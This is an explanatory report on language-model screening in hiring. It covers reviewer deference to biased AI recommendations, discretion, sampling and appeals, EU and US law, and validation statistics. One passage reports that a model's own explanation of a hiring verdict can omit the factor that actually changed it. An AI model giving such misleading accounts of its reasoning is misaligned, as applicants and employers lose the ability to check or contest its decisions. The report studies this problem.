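A reviewer may have several documents about an applicant that all come from a language model. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise the interviews. One put the AI summaries in candidates' files for the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary omits the engineer's account of how she tested her code, a low score for testing will seem to confirm the summary, although the omission may have caused the low score. To check the model, the reviewer needs the original résumé, the interview recording or a sample of the applicant's work.

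Checking originals takes up time that employers hope to save. *Better Together* (2025), the study of AI interviews at micro1, estimates that the interviews cut the work recruiters do to fill 35 final interview places from about 160 hours to 82. An employer could use some of those 78 hours to read rejected applications, but it would then save less time.

Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise errors. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing practice in evaluating applicants, though some used AI to learn about unfamiliar jobs. Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than they have formally. Several recruiters described pressure from management to use more AI. If an employer also requires a written reason for disagreeing with the model but not for agreeing, overruling it becomes harder than accepting its output.

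### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online without regard to hiring experience. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview.

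Two candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. All four were men, with work histories that the researchers had matched for quality. Their names and memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate, also a man, was clearly unqualified, which helped disguise the purpose of the study and identify participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

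The first round had no AI recommendations. The other three had recommendations that the researchers simulated to be balanced, moderately biased or strongly biased, with one type per round in random order. For the moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real embedding models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. The strongly biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

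The table shows, in per cent, how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants chose two white candidates. The 16 jobs included well-paid ones, such as construction manager, and low-paid ones, such as housekeeper.

| AI's recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
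| Balanced | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Strongly favour white candidates | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Strongly favour the other group | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

People chose candidates from the two groups at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices closely matched them. When the bias was strong, people chose candidates from the group the AI favoured 85 to 91% of the time.

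These results don't show that people would choose a weaker candidate because the AI recommended one. The four main candidates were about equally good, so a participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Each participant also saw only a few recommendations, which made any pattern in them hard to notice. But many real shortlists contain close calls, and if recruiters settle them all with the same biased tool, one group will lose most of them.

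Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone associates, for example, white people with high status. Participants who took it first made choices that were up to 13 percentage points less stereotypical. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and taking the test first seemed to affect choices in general rather than how closely people followed the AI.

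People who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. They changed their choices by an average of 4 points compared with the round without AI when strong bias matched common stereotypes, and by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people resist a bias more easily when it is familiar. Hiring experience made no clear difference in this exploratory analysis.

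The effect of a recommendation also depends on which model makes it. According to *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), more accurate models improved people's hiring choices, but some models reduced bias in the joint human-AI decisions while others increased it.

### Evidence from professional recruiters

Professional recruiters can partly correct a model's list. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a matching model suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review the list or skip it, and could always search the database themselves. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

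The researchers divided women's contact rate by men's, a measure similar to the impact ratio. To calculate it for the AI alone, they assumed that the AI contacted the same number of candidates for each job as the recruiter had, choosing those it ranked highest.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter's choices from the AI's list | 0.79 |
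| Recruiter's own search, list skipped | 0.81 |
| Recruiter's own search after reviewing the list | 0.88 |
| List and own search combined | 0.85 |

The comparison between reviewing and skipping the list is uncertain because recruiters chose which jobs to use it for. They may have used it more for jobs that suited the women in the database. But their choice of jobs can't explain the effect of reviewing the list. In the jobs where they reviewed it, the ratio rose from 0.71 for the AI's top candidates to 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from the list.

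The Danish recruiters also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They viewed 106 CVs per job on average and could look for people the model had missed. Still, a ratio closer to 1 doesn't show that they chose better candidates, because it doesn't account for qualifications and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

A more accurate model can make recruiters less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with better AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Suppose one model makes 15 mistakes in 100 cases and an alert reviewer catches half, while a better model makes 8 and a complacent reviewer catches none. The better model then leaves 8 mistakes uncorrected, compared with 7.5 for the less accurate one.

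Recruiters can also distrust AI. In an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, recruiters trusted a human expert's recommendations more than an AI's. But people's opinion of an AI's recommendations may not predict whether they follow them. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them.

AI's influence can be useful if its advice is good. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026), a Macquarie University article about the university's own research, reports that AI designed to promote inclusion can reduce disability discrimination by HR professionals. If people tend to follow recommendations, the quality of those recommendations matters more than whether a person reviews them.

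### When overruling makes selection worse

The best-known evidence against managers' discretion predates LLM screeners. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three groups by predicted suitability, but managers could pass over higher-rated applicants for lower-rated ones. New workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

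This result supports limits on overruling a test that predicts how long people stay. It doesn't justify the same deference to a language model's score, which usually has no record of predicting this. A manager who ignores the difference between scores of 72 and 68 may be ignoring random variation. Human judgment isn't a safe default either, since Avery and colleagues found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that the AI's did not show.

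Discretion is most likely to help when the recruiter has relevant information that the model lacked. If she phones the engineer and learns that "designed PostgreSQL tables" meant three years of daily SQL work, she has a good reason to overrule the model's finding of "no SQL". Rejecting someone because he "wouldn't fit in" probably adds no evidence about his work. Several recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* had returned to gut instinct or "vibe checks" because they no longer trusted polished applications.

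To find out which kind of discretion it has, an employer can record the reason for each exception at the time. It can then interview both the applicants the recruiter preferred and those the model preferred, without telling the interviewer who chose whom. Looking only at people hired as exceptions doesn't show how the applicants they displaced would have done.

### What the reviewer's screen can change

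If a reviewer judges an application before she sees the model's verdict, her first opinion can't depend on it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, used this order to measure how much the AI's advice changed people's answers. An employer could measure the same thing for each recruiter. The method saves no reading time, so it suits a shortlist or a random sample better than a full set of 1,000 applications.

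A system can also present evidence without recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared this approach, known as hypothesis-driven AI, with ordinary recommendations. People took 49 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven AI and 29 with recommendations, and their accuracy did not clearly differ. But recommendations led people to say yes on less evidence, while the hypothesis-driven design had no clear effect on how much evidence they needed. An employer that checked only accuracy would miss such a shift, though its size could differ in hiring.

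Hiding the ranking may encourage reviewers to look beyond the top few names. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with AI rankings of applicants in which people who searched through more of the available information selected better candidates. Reminding people of their responsibility or explaining the AI's possible flaws did not change this relationship. The more diligent participants may also have been better judges, so the result doesn't prove that hiding ranks would help. An employer can test this by showing some recruiters the ranked shortlist and others the same shortlist in random order.

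Linking each claim to its source text makes checking faster. Next to "no SQL", the screen could show the passages the model used, and the recruiter would see the line about PostgreSQL. A link helps less when the model missed the relevant passage, so the full résumé should be one click away. Links also help only if reviewers open them, and the interview transcripts in *Resume-ing Control* suggest that many would not.

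Showing uncertainty and ties could help with close calls, where people seem most willing to follow the AI. If five runs gave an applicant scores between 66 and 75, the screen can show that range instead of a single score of 72. If the model rates two engineers as equally qualified, the screen can show a tie, and a stated rule or a lottery can decide between them. None of these experiments tested either display with recruiters, so an employer should check whether the displays change decisions.

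Another choice is which role to give the model. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 roles for language models in 113 papers on decision-making. In tests on medical cases, the models' outputs changed with the role, though results from diagnosis may not carry over to hiring. A recruiter could, for example, write her own assessment before asking the model what evidence she had missed, so that she forms the first judgment herself.

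### Reviewing the rejected applicants

None of these screens helps an applicant whom the software has already removed, so the employer has to send some rejected applications to a person. If recruiters read a random 100 of the 940 rejected backend applications and find four people who deserved an interview, the best estimate is about 38 such people in the whole group. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 90. The reviewers should read these applications mixed with accepted ones and without seeing the model's verdicts, because knowing that the model rejected someone could influence them.

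Random samples measure how common a problem is but find few of the people affected, and a targeted search can find more. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that estimates how strongly bias affected each decision and ranks the most suspicious ones first. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random 5%. The top 1% alone contained half of them, so the remaining cases were much harder to find. Because the method looks for bias, it could miss a qualified engineer whom the system rejected because of a parsing error, so an employer needs random samples as well as targeted ones.

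### Notice, correction and appeal

An applicant can often spot a factual error in her assessment immediately, but only if the employer shows it to her. If the employer says only that it has "decided to move forward with other candidates", she has nothing to correct. An employer gives useful notice by telling her that software assessed her application, which documents it used and what it recorded about the job's requirements.

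The best time to correct a fact is before the decision. After the engineer uploads her résumé, the system could show her "REST: found; testing: found; SQL: not found". She could then point to the line about PostgreSQL before the model gives her a score. Some people would add false claims, so the employer should verify corrections. This step fixes errors of fact, but the applicant needs an appeal to challenge a bad requirement or an unfair weighting.

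An appeal does little for the applicant if the reviewer only confirms that the model produced the recorded score. The reviewer should read the original application, preferably before seeing the first verdict, and have the authority to put the applicant back in the process while the job is still open. The work may be manageable. If a tenth of the 940 rejected applicants appealed and each review took ten minutes, the total would be about 16 hours.

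Letting applicants appeal may also keep some from withdrawing, since the survey of 1,919 people linked withdrawal to doubts about a process's legitimacy. But if appeals almost never change decisions, they could make the process look more legitimate without making it more accurate, so the employer should track how many appeals succeed and why.

Appeals also help only people who know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. If a search of archived applications never retrieves a past applicant, she receives no rejection and so has nothing to appeal. Only the employer can find such applicants, by checking whom its search leaves out.

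## What the law requires of employers and vendors

A rejected applicant's right to demand a reason, a correction or a second look depends partly on where she applies. Much of the relevant law is older than language models and covers any selection method, from a keyword filter to a chatbot. Newer laws on AI add duties to inform people, explain decisions, supervise the system and test it. The EU's AI Act divides these duties between "providers", usually the vendors, and "deployers", here the employers that use the system.

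Several of the newer duties have not taken effect yet. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, notice | 5 July 2023 (enforcement) |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | No inferring of emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| California civil rights regulations | No discrimination through automated systems, four years of records | 1 October 2025 |
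| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | No discriminatory use of AI, notice | 1 January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, access, sometimes a right to opt out | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Human corroboration of discipline and dismissal | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management, oversight, logs, notice | 2 December 2027 |

### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

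The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (wording quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray) and systems for decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of work.

Leaving the final decision to a recruiter doesn't take a screening tool out of this class. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the classification depends on whether the tool's output materially influences the decision, for example which candidates advance. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already completed. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the rules may also apply directly to an American or British company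 that uses AI to assess candidates based in the EU.

Ropes & Gray says that everyday assistants that draft job advertisements and annual reviews are generally not high-risk, but warns that the line isn't always clear-cut. A recruiter who asks such an assistant to score résumés is probably putting it to a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants can legally become its provider, because it has given the tool a high-risk purpose. The employer then takes on duties such as risk management and technical documentation.

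The chatbot's original provider normally has to help with documents and access for testing. But under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this obligation does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have the legal duties of a vendor but lack the information a vendor would have.

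These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and worker management, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

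If a vendor has put a type of system on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Until then, the vendor can keep selling the same type to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. How long an LLM screener stays exempt depends largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change. A new model can alter many verdicts, but the amended article doesn't mention model updates.

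### Avoiding discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and it normally requires intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that excludes one group much more than another without sufficient justification. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

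In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the difference in outcomes between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served it as well. The employer's best evidence is a validation study that links the score to the work. Agreement with recruiters' judgments is weaker evidence, but language-model scores seldom have stronger support.

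The four-fifths guideline, issued by federal agencies in 1978, is a rule of thumb for the applicant's first step. It generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is not a legal limit, and a ratio below it may mean little when few people applied. Smaller differences can also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant.

Some audit findings don't fit well as either disparate impact or disparate treatment. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names, but the impact ratio was still far above four fifths. An employer that didn't know about the effect would also lack the intent that disparate treatment normally requires, though one that knew and kept using the model would be harder to defend.

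Federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs because of race or sex, even to correct a low ratio. An employer with a low ratio has to change the requirement or the screener for everyone, or show that the existing practice is justified.

An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles federal complaints about job discrimination, decided to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue.

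Some states also have their own rules. Illinois forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, promotion or dismissal, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Under California's regulations, the state's discrimination law applies to automated systems, and whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a dispute.

### Whether the vendor is liable too

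Employers remain responsible for discrimination when they use someone else's software. A contract may let them recover money from the vendor, but it doesn't stop an applicant from suing the employer. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether an applicant can also sue the vendor.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its platform, often within minutes of applying. In 2024 the court held that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated screening to it. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action by applicants over 40.

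*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports the latest ruling, of 22 June 2026. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. Workday also argued that California law does not protect applicants outside California who seek jobs outside the state. She rejected this argument because the company allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

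The ruling allows these claims to proceed but does not find that the software discriminates. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications and is rigorously tested. Mobley first sued within months of ChatGPT's release, so his original complaint concerns older screening software, but the reasoning about agents would also apply to a vendor whose product contains a language model. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools, which suggests how large a vendor's exposure could become.

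### Telling people

In New York City, an employer must notify local candidates at least ten business days before using a covered tool and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. An older Illinois law requires an explanation and the applicant's consent before AI analyses a video interview.

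From December 2027, employers in the EU will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they also have to notify affected workers and their representatives when they use such a system in the workplace. A dated copy of the notice and a record of who received it before the assessment would be good evidence that an employer had met any of these duties, but a general line about "innovative technology" in a privacy policy would not.

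General privacy laws often don't cover job applicants. Connecticut's privacy act lets consumers opt out of some automated profiling, but it exempts data that employers hold about people as applicants or employees. California's privacy law covers both. From January 2027, larger businesses there will have to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring, and give them access to information about how it reached the result. Applicants will also be able to opt out in some cases.

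*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a lawsuit from January 2026, could give American applicants much stronger rights. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold, the company behind Match Score, secretly compiles reports on applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. They argue that these are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates or its customers have provided, and denies scraping social media.

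The dispute is about whether Eightfold acts as a consumer reporting agency. It looks like one if it assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to employers, but less so if it only provides software that an employer uses to read its own applications. The legal test doesn't depend on whether a language model produces the score.

If the plaintiffs are right, an employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining the report and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She would also be able to dispute errors. Few other American rules would let her correct a parsing error in time.

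### Explaining decisions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in a case about an automated credit check. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in terms that person can understand, and a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different data would have changed the result. An employer could do this by rerunning the screener with SQL added to the backend engineer's résumé.

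Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that an employer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies even if a person helped make the decision. An applicant can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the employer has to answer the applicant, and the vendor supplies the information the employer needs.

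It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so an employer could argue that no screener counts as high-risk before December 2027. The exemption for older systems might also deny the right to people assessed by those systems.

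Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, required employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, let the person affected correct wrong data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. The legislature later postponed the Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026. Lawmakers kept the Act under revision, so its text and start date may have changed for employers recruiting in Colorado.

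These duties presuppose that the employer knows why its system reached a verdict. A language model's own explanation can omit the factor that changed the result, as Karvonen and Marks found for race and gender. The employer's explanation is more defensible if it covers the parts the employer controls, such as the requirements, the cutoff and the data the parser extracted, and includes the result of a test like the one with SQL.

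### Keeping a person in charge

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job application usually has such an effect. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

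A token human reviewer may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score could be the decision if recruiters nearly always follow it. Records of what reviewers read, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the score would therefore be better evidence of human involvement than a policy stating that a human decides.

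The AI Act will require employers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A broader duty to promote knowledge of AI among staff already applies, but the European Union weakened it in 2026. Employers must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more concretely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology may count as replacing human judgment, which triggers the duties of notice and access.

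California has also legislated on decisions about existing workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025, calling its restrictions overly broad. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that he signed a revised version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) reports that the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

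If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, lists managers' evaluations, colleagues' reviews and personnel files as examples. The worker must receive written notice that the employer primarily used AI, a description of the data and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

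The value of this check depends on where the other information came from. If a language model drafted the manager's evaluation and summarised the colleagues' comments, three documents may repeat the same invented detail. The word "primarily" is also open to dispute, since an employer may say that the AI's recommendation was only one factor among several. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does not protect rejected applicants.

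The EU has a stricter rule for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. A directive requires a human to make any decision to end these workers' contracts or suspend their accounts. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

### Testing and keeping records

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to make employers test screening tools. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require tests for age or disability.

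The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply. The rules also exclude software that only converts a résumé from a PDF or transcribes an interview, although errors at that stage can determine the outcome.

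Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may not have been breaking the law, since it applies only to employers that use a covered tool, and outsiders can't tell which ones do. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

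Even a published audit can miss a serious fault, because it may combine a year of results from many jobs. For example, if a screener disadvantages group B only for the backend job, the combined results may not show it.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend job | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All other jobs | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Whole year | 490 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

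The yearly ratio of 0.96 looks excellent, but backend applicants in group B advance half as often as those in group A. Sellers mentions Stanford research with the same conclusion, that a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still screen people out systematically. The problem can be larger in New York, where an audit may pool data from several employers, so that the published figure gives little information about any one of them. An employer could meet the city's rule and still face a disparate-impact claim about the backend job.

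The EU AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, document accuracy and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Vendors of recruitment systems generally carry out that assessment themselves. Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and make sure the data they enter are relevant. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms.

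Testing for bias requires information about race, disability and other characteristics that European privacy law strictly protects. The 2026 amendment allows both employers and vendors to process such data for this purpose when nothing else, including synthetic data, would work. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it afterwards. The provision expressly does not require employers to run such tests.

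California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The AI Act requires them to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an adviser's warning that many employers regard this work as the vendor's job and cannot show how they use, monitor and log each system.

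Even complete logs may not settle a dispute about a language model's decision. Checking whether a detail affected the decision requires rerunning the same version of the model with that detail changed, and the provider may have withdrawn that version. None of the record-keeping rules described here requires a model's developer to keep an old version running.

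## Testing a system before and during use

For a single job, an employer can rarely tell whether a screener works by using it for a year and then looking at how the new employees perform. Because of the selective labels problem, the employer has performance records only for the people it hired, and Zhao and Wei stress that the other outcomes are missing, not negative. If the records count every rejected applicant as a failure, all of the screener's rejections will seem correct.

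The people a company hires are more alike than its applicants were, which researchers call range restriction. If applicants for a backend job score from 20 to 95 but everyone hired scored above 75, even a good screener's scores will correlate only weakly with job performance among the hires.

Performance ratings are noisy too. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an average reliability of 0.61 for ratings of non-managers and 0.46 for ratings of managers. Multiplying by the square root of the reliability, as for interviews, reduces a correlation of 0.30 with actual performance to about 0.23 with ratings of non-managers and 0.20 with ratings of managers.

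### Correcting for the narrow range

The usual correction, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives as Thorndike Case 2, estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among the hires. Let $r$ be the correlation among the hires, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. With $r = 0.20$ and $u = 1.5$,

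$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}} = \frac{0.20 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.04 \times 1.25}} \approx 0.29$$

The formula assumes that the employer selected people on the score alone, that performance rises with the score in a straight line, and that performance varies equally around that line at every score.

Le and Schmidt (2006) write in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that the first assumption almost never holds, because employers also go by recommendation letters and personal impressions. The formula then typically gives too low an estimate. Researchers have also overestimated validity by correcting too much. About 80% of the studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed tested current employees, whose range of scores is usually only slightly restricted, but researchers had applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants. Sackett and colleagues'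 revised estimates, which also draw on newer data, put the average validity of structured interviews at 0.42 instead of 0.51, and of unstructured interviews at 0.19 instead of 0.38.

Sackett and colleagues therefore advise against any correction when the degree of restriction is unknown. An employer testing a résumé screener is in a better position than most, because it can measure $u$ directly by running the screener on past applications. It should still publish the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the corrected figures for university admissions tests, considers corrected results untrustworthy until someone has tested the assumptions behind them.

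### How many hires a test needs

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real relationship of a given size four times out of five. For a correlation $r$ and the usual 5% significance level, the formula in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* gives

$$n = \left( \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1+r}{1-r}} \right)^2 + 3$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194 hires, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 783. A company that hires ten backend engineers a year would need 19 years for the first and 78 for the second.

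These figures refer to the correlation among the hires, which noise and the narrow range have weakened. With $u = 1.5$ and a rating reliability of 0.61, a correlation of 0.30 with actual performance among applicants shrinks to about 0.16 among the hires, which takes about 300 people to detect. A small study can easily mislead in either direction. If 20 hires show a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.59, so the screener could predict performance very well or tend to rank weaker performers higher.

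### What "95% accuracy" can mean

Few employers can measure outcomes well, so most have to test something else. Zhao and Wei arrange tests in six levels, from single résumé fields to what happens after hiring, and argue that a conclusion should go no further than the level tested. The table applies their scheme to a vendor's claim of "95% accuracy".

| Level | What the 95% could be | What it would support | What it would leave open |
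|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Résumé fields the parser extracts correctly | The software reads résumés well | Whether the errors affect decisive skills |
| Pair | Person-job pairs the model labels correctly | The model can predict that label | Whether suitable people reach the model at all |
| List | Qualified people in the archive who make the shortlist | The search finds suitable people | Whether the reasons for each assessment hold up |
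| Case | Assessments that experts uphold after checking the evidence | The assessments follow from the evidence | Whether the system acts on them properly |
| Action sequence | Tasks an agent completes without a forbidden step | The workflow runs as intended | Whether the people it finds do well in the job |
| Outcome | Hires who are still employed after a year | People hired this way tend to stay | Whether the screener is the reason |

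A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy can mean little by itself. If each résumé has 30 fields and the system gets 95% of them right, it makes an average of 1.5 errors per applicant. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, a program that rejects everyone is still 95% accurate. A buyer should ask what the vendor counted, who decided the right answers, which applicants and which version of the system it tested, and how a simple rule would have scored on the same data.

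Zhao and Wei add that vendors of systems that help decide who gets a job should compare them with a strong existing method, such as a structured interview, instead of a weak prompt. They also want vendors to show how much recruiters disagree among themselves before calling a system's agreement with one recruiter "human-level". Claims that a system caused a result need a comparison group. If 95% of hires stayed, for example, the same share might have stayed under the old method.

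The levels rank how much a claim covers, not the quality of the study, so a careful test of parsing can be worth more than a careless study of retention. The pairs that Castleman and colleagues constructed belong to the second level, and an employer can build such pairs from its own job postings.

### Four ways to get better evidence

In a silent trial, the screener scores live applications while recruiters decide as before, without seeing the scores. The scores can't influence who gets an interview, so the employer can later compare them with the interview results. The trial costs little and changes nothing for applicants. But it yields outcomes only for the people recruiters chose, and it doesn't show how recruiters would react to the scores. The employer should store each score with its date, because rescoring later could use information that wasn't available at the time.

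Randomly advancing some low-scored applicants fills part of this gap. Suppose the screener rejects 940 of 1,000 backend applicants. The employer could interview a random 10 of the 100 just below the cutoff and a random 10 of the other 840, without telling the interviewers who they are. Each qualified person in the first group then stands for 10 people and each in the second for 84. In general, if person $i$ had a chance $p_i$ of being picked, the estimated number of qualified people among those rejected is

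$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i \,\text{qualified}} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If two of the first ten pass, the employer has probably rejected about 20 qualified people near the cutoff. If none of the second ten pass, the employer has only weak evidence about the other 840 and has to combine results from many vacancies. Some of these applicants will get jobs, which also widens the range of scores among the hires. The extra interviews cost money, but it would be hard to justify giving these applicants the places of higher-scored ones. Zhao and Wei list random selection among the remedies that have worked in search engines but still need testing in recruitment.

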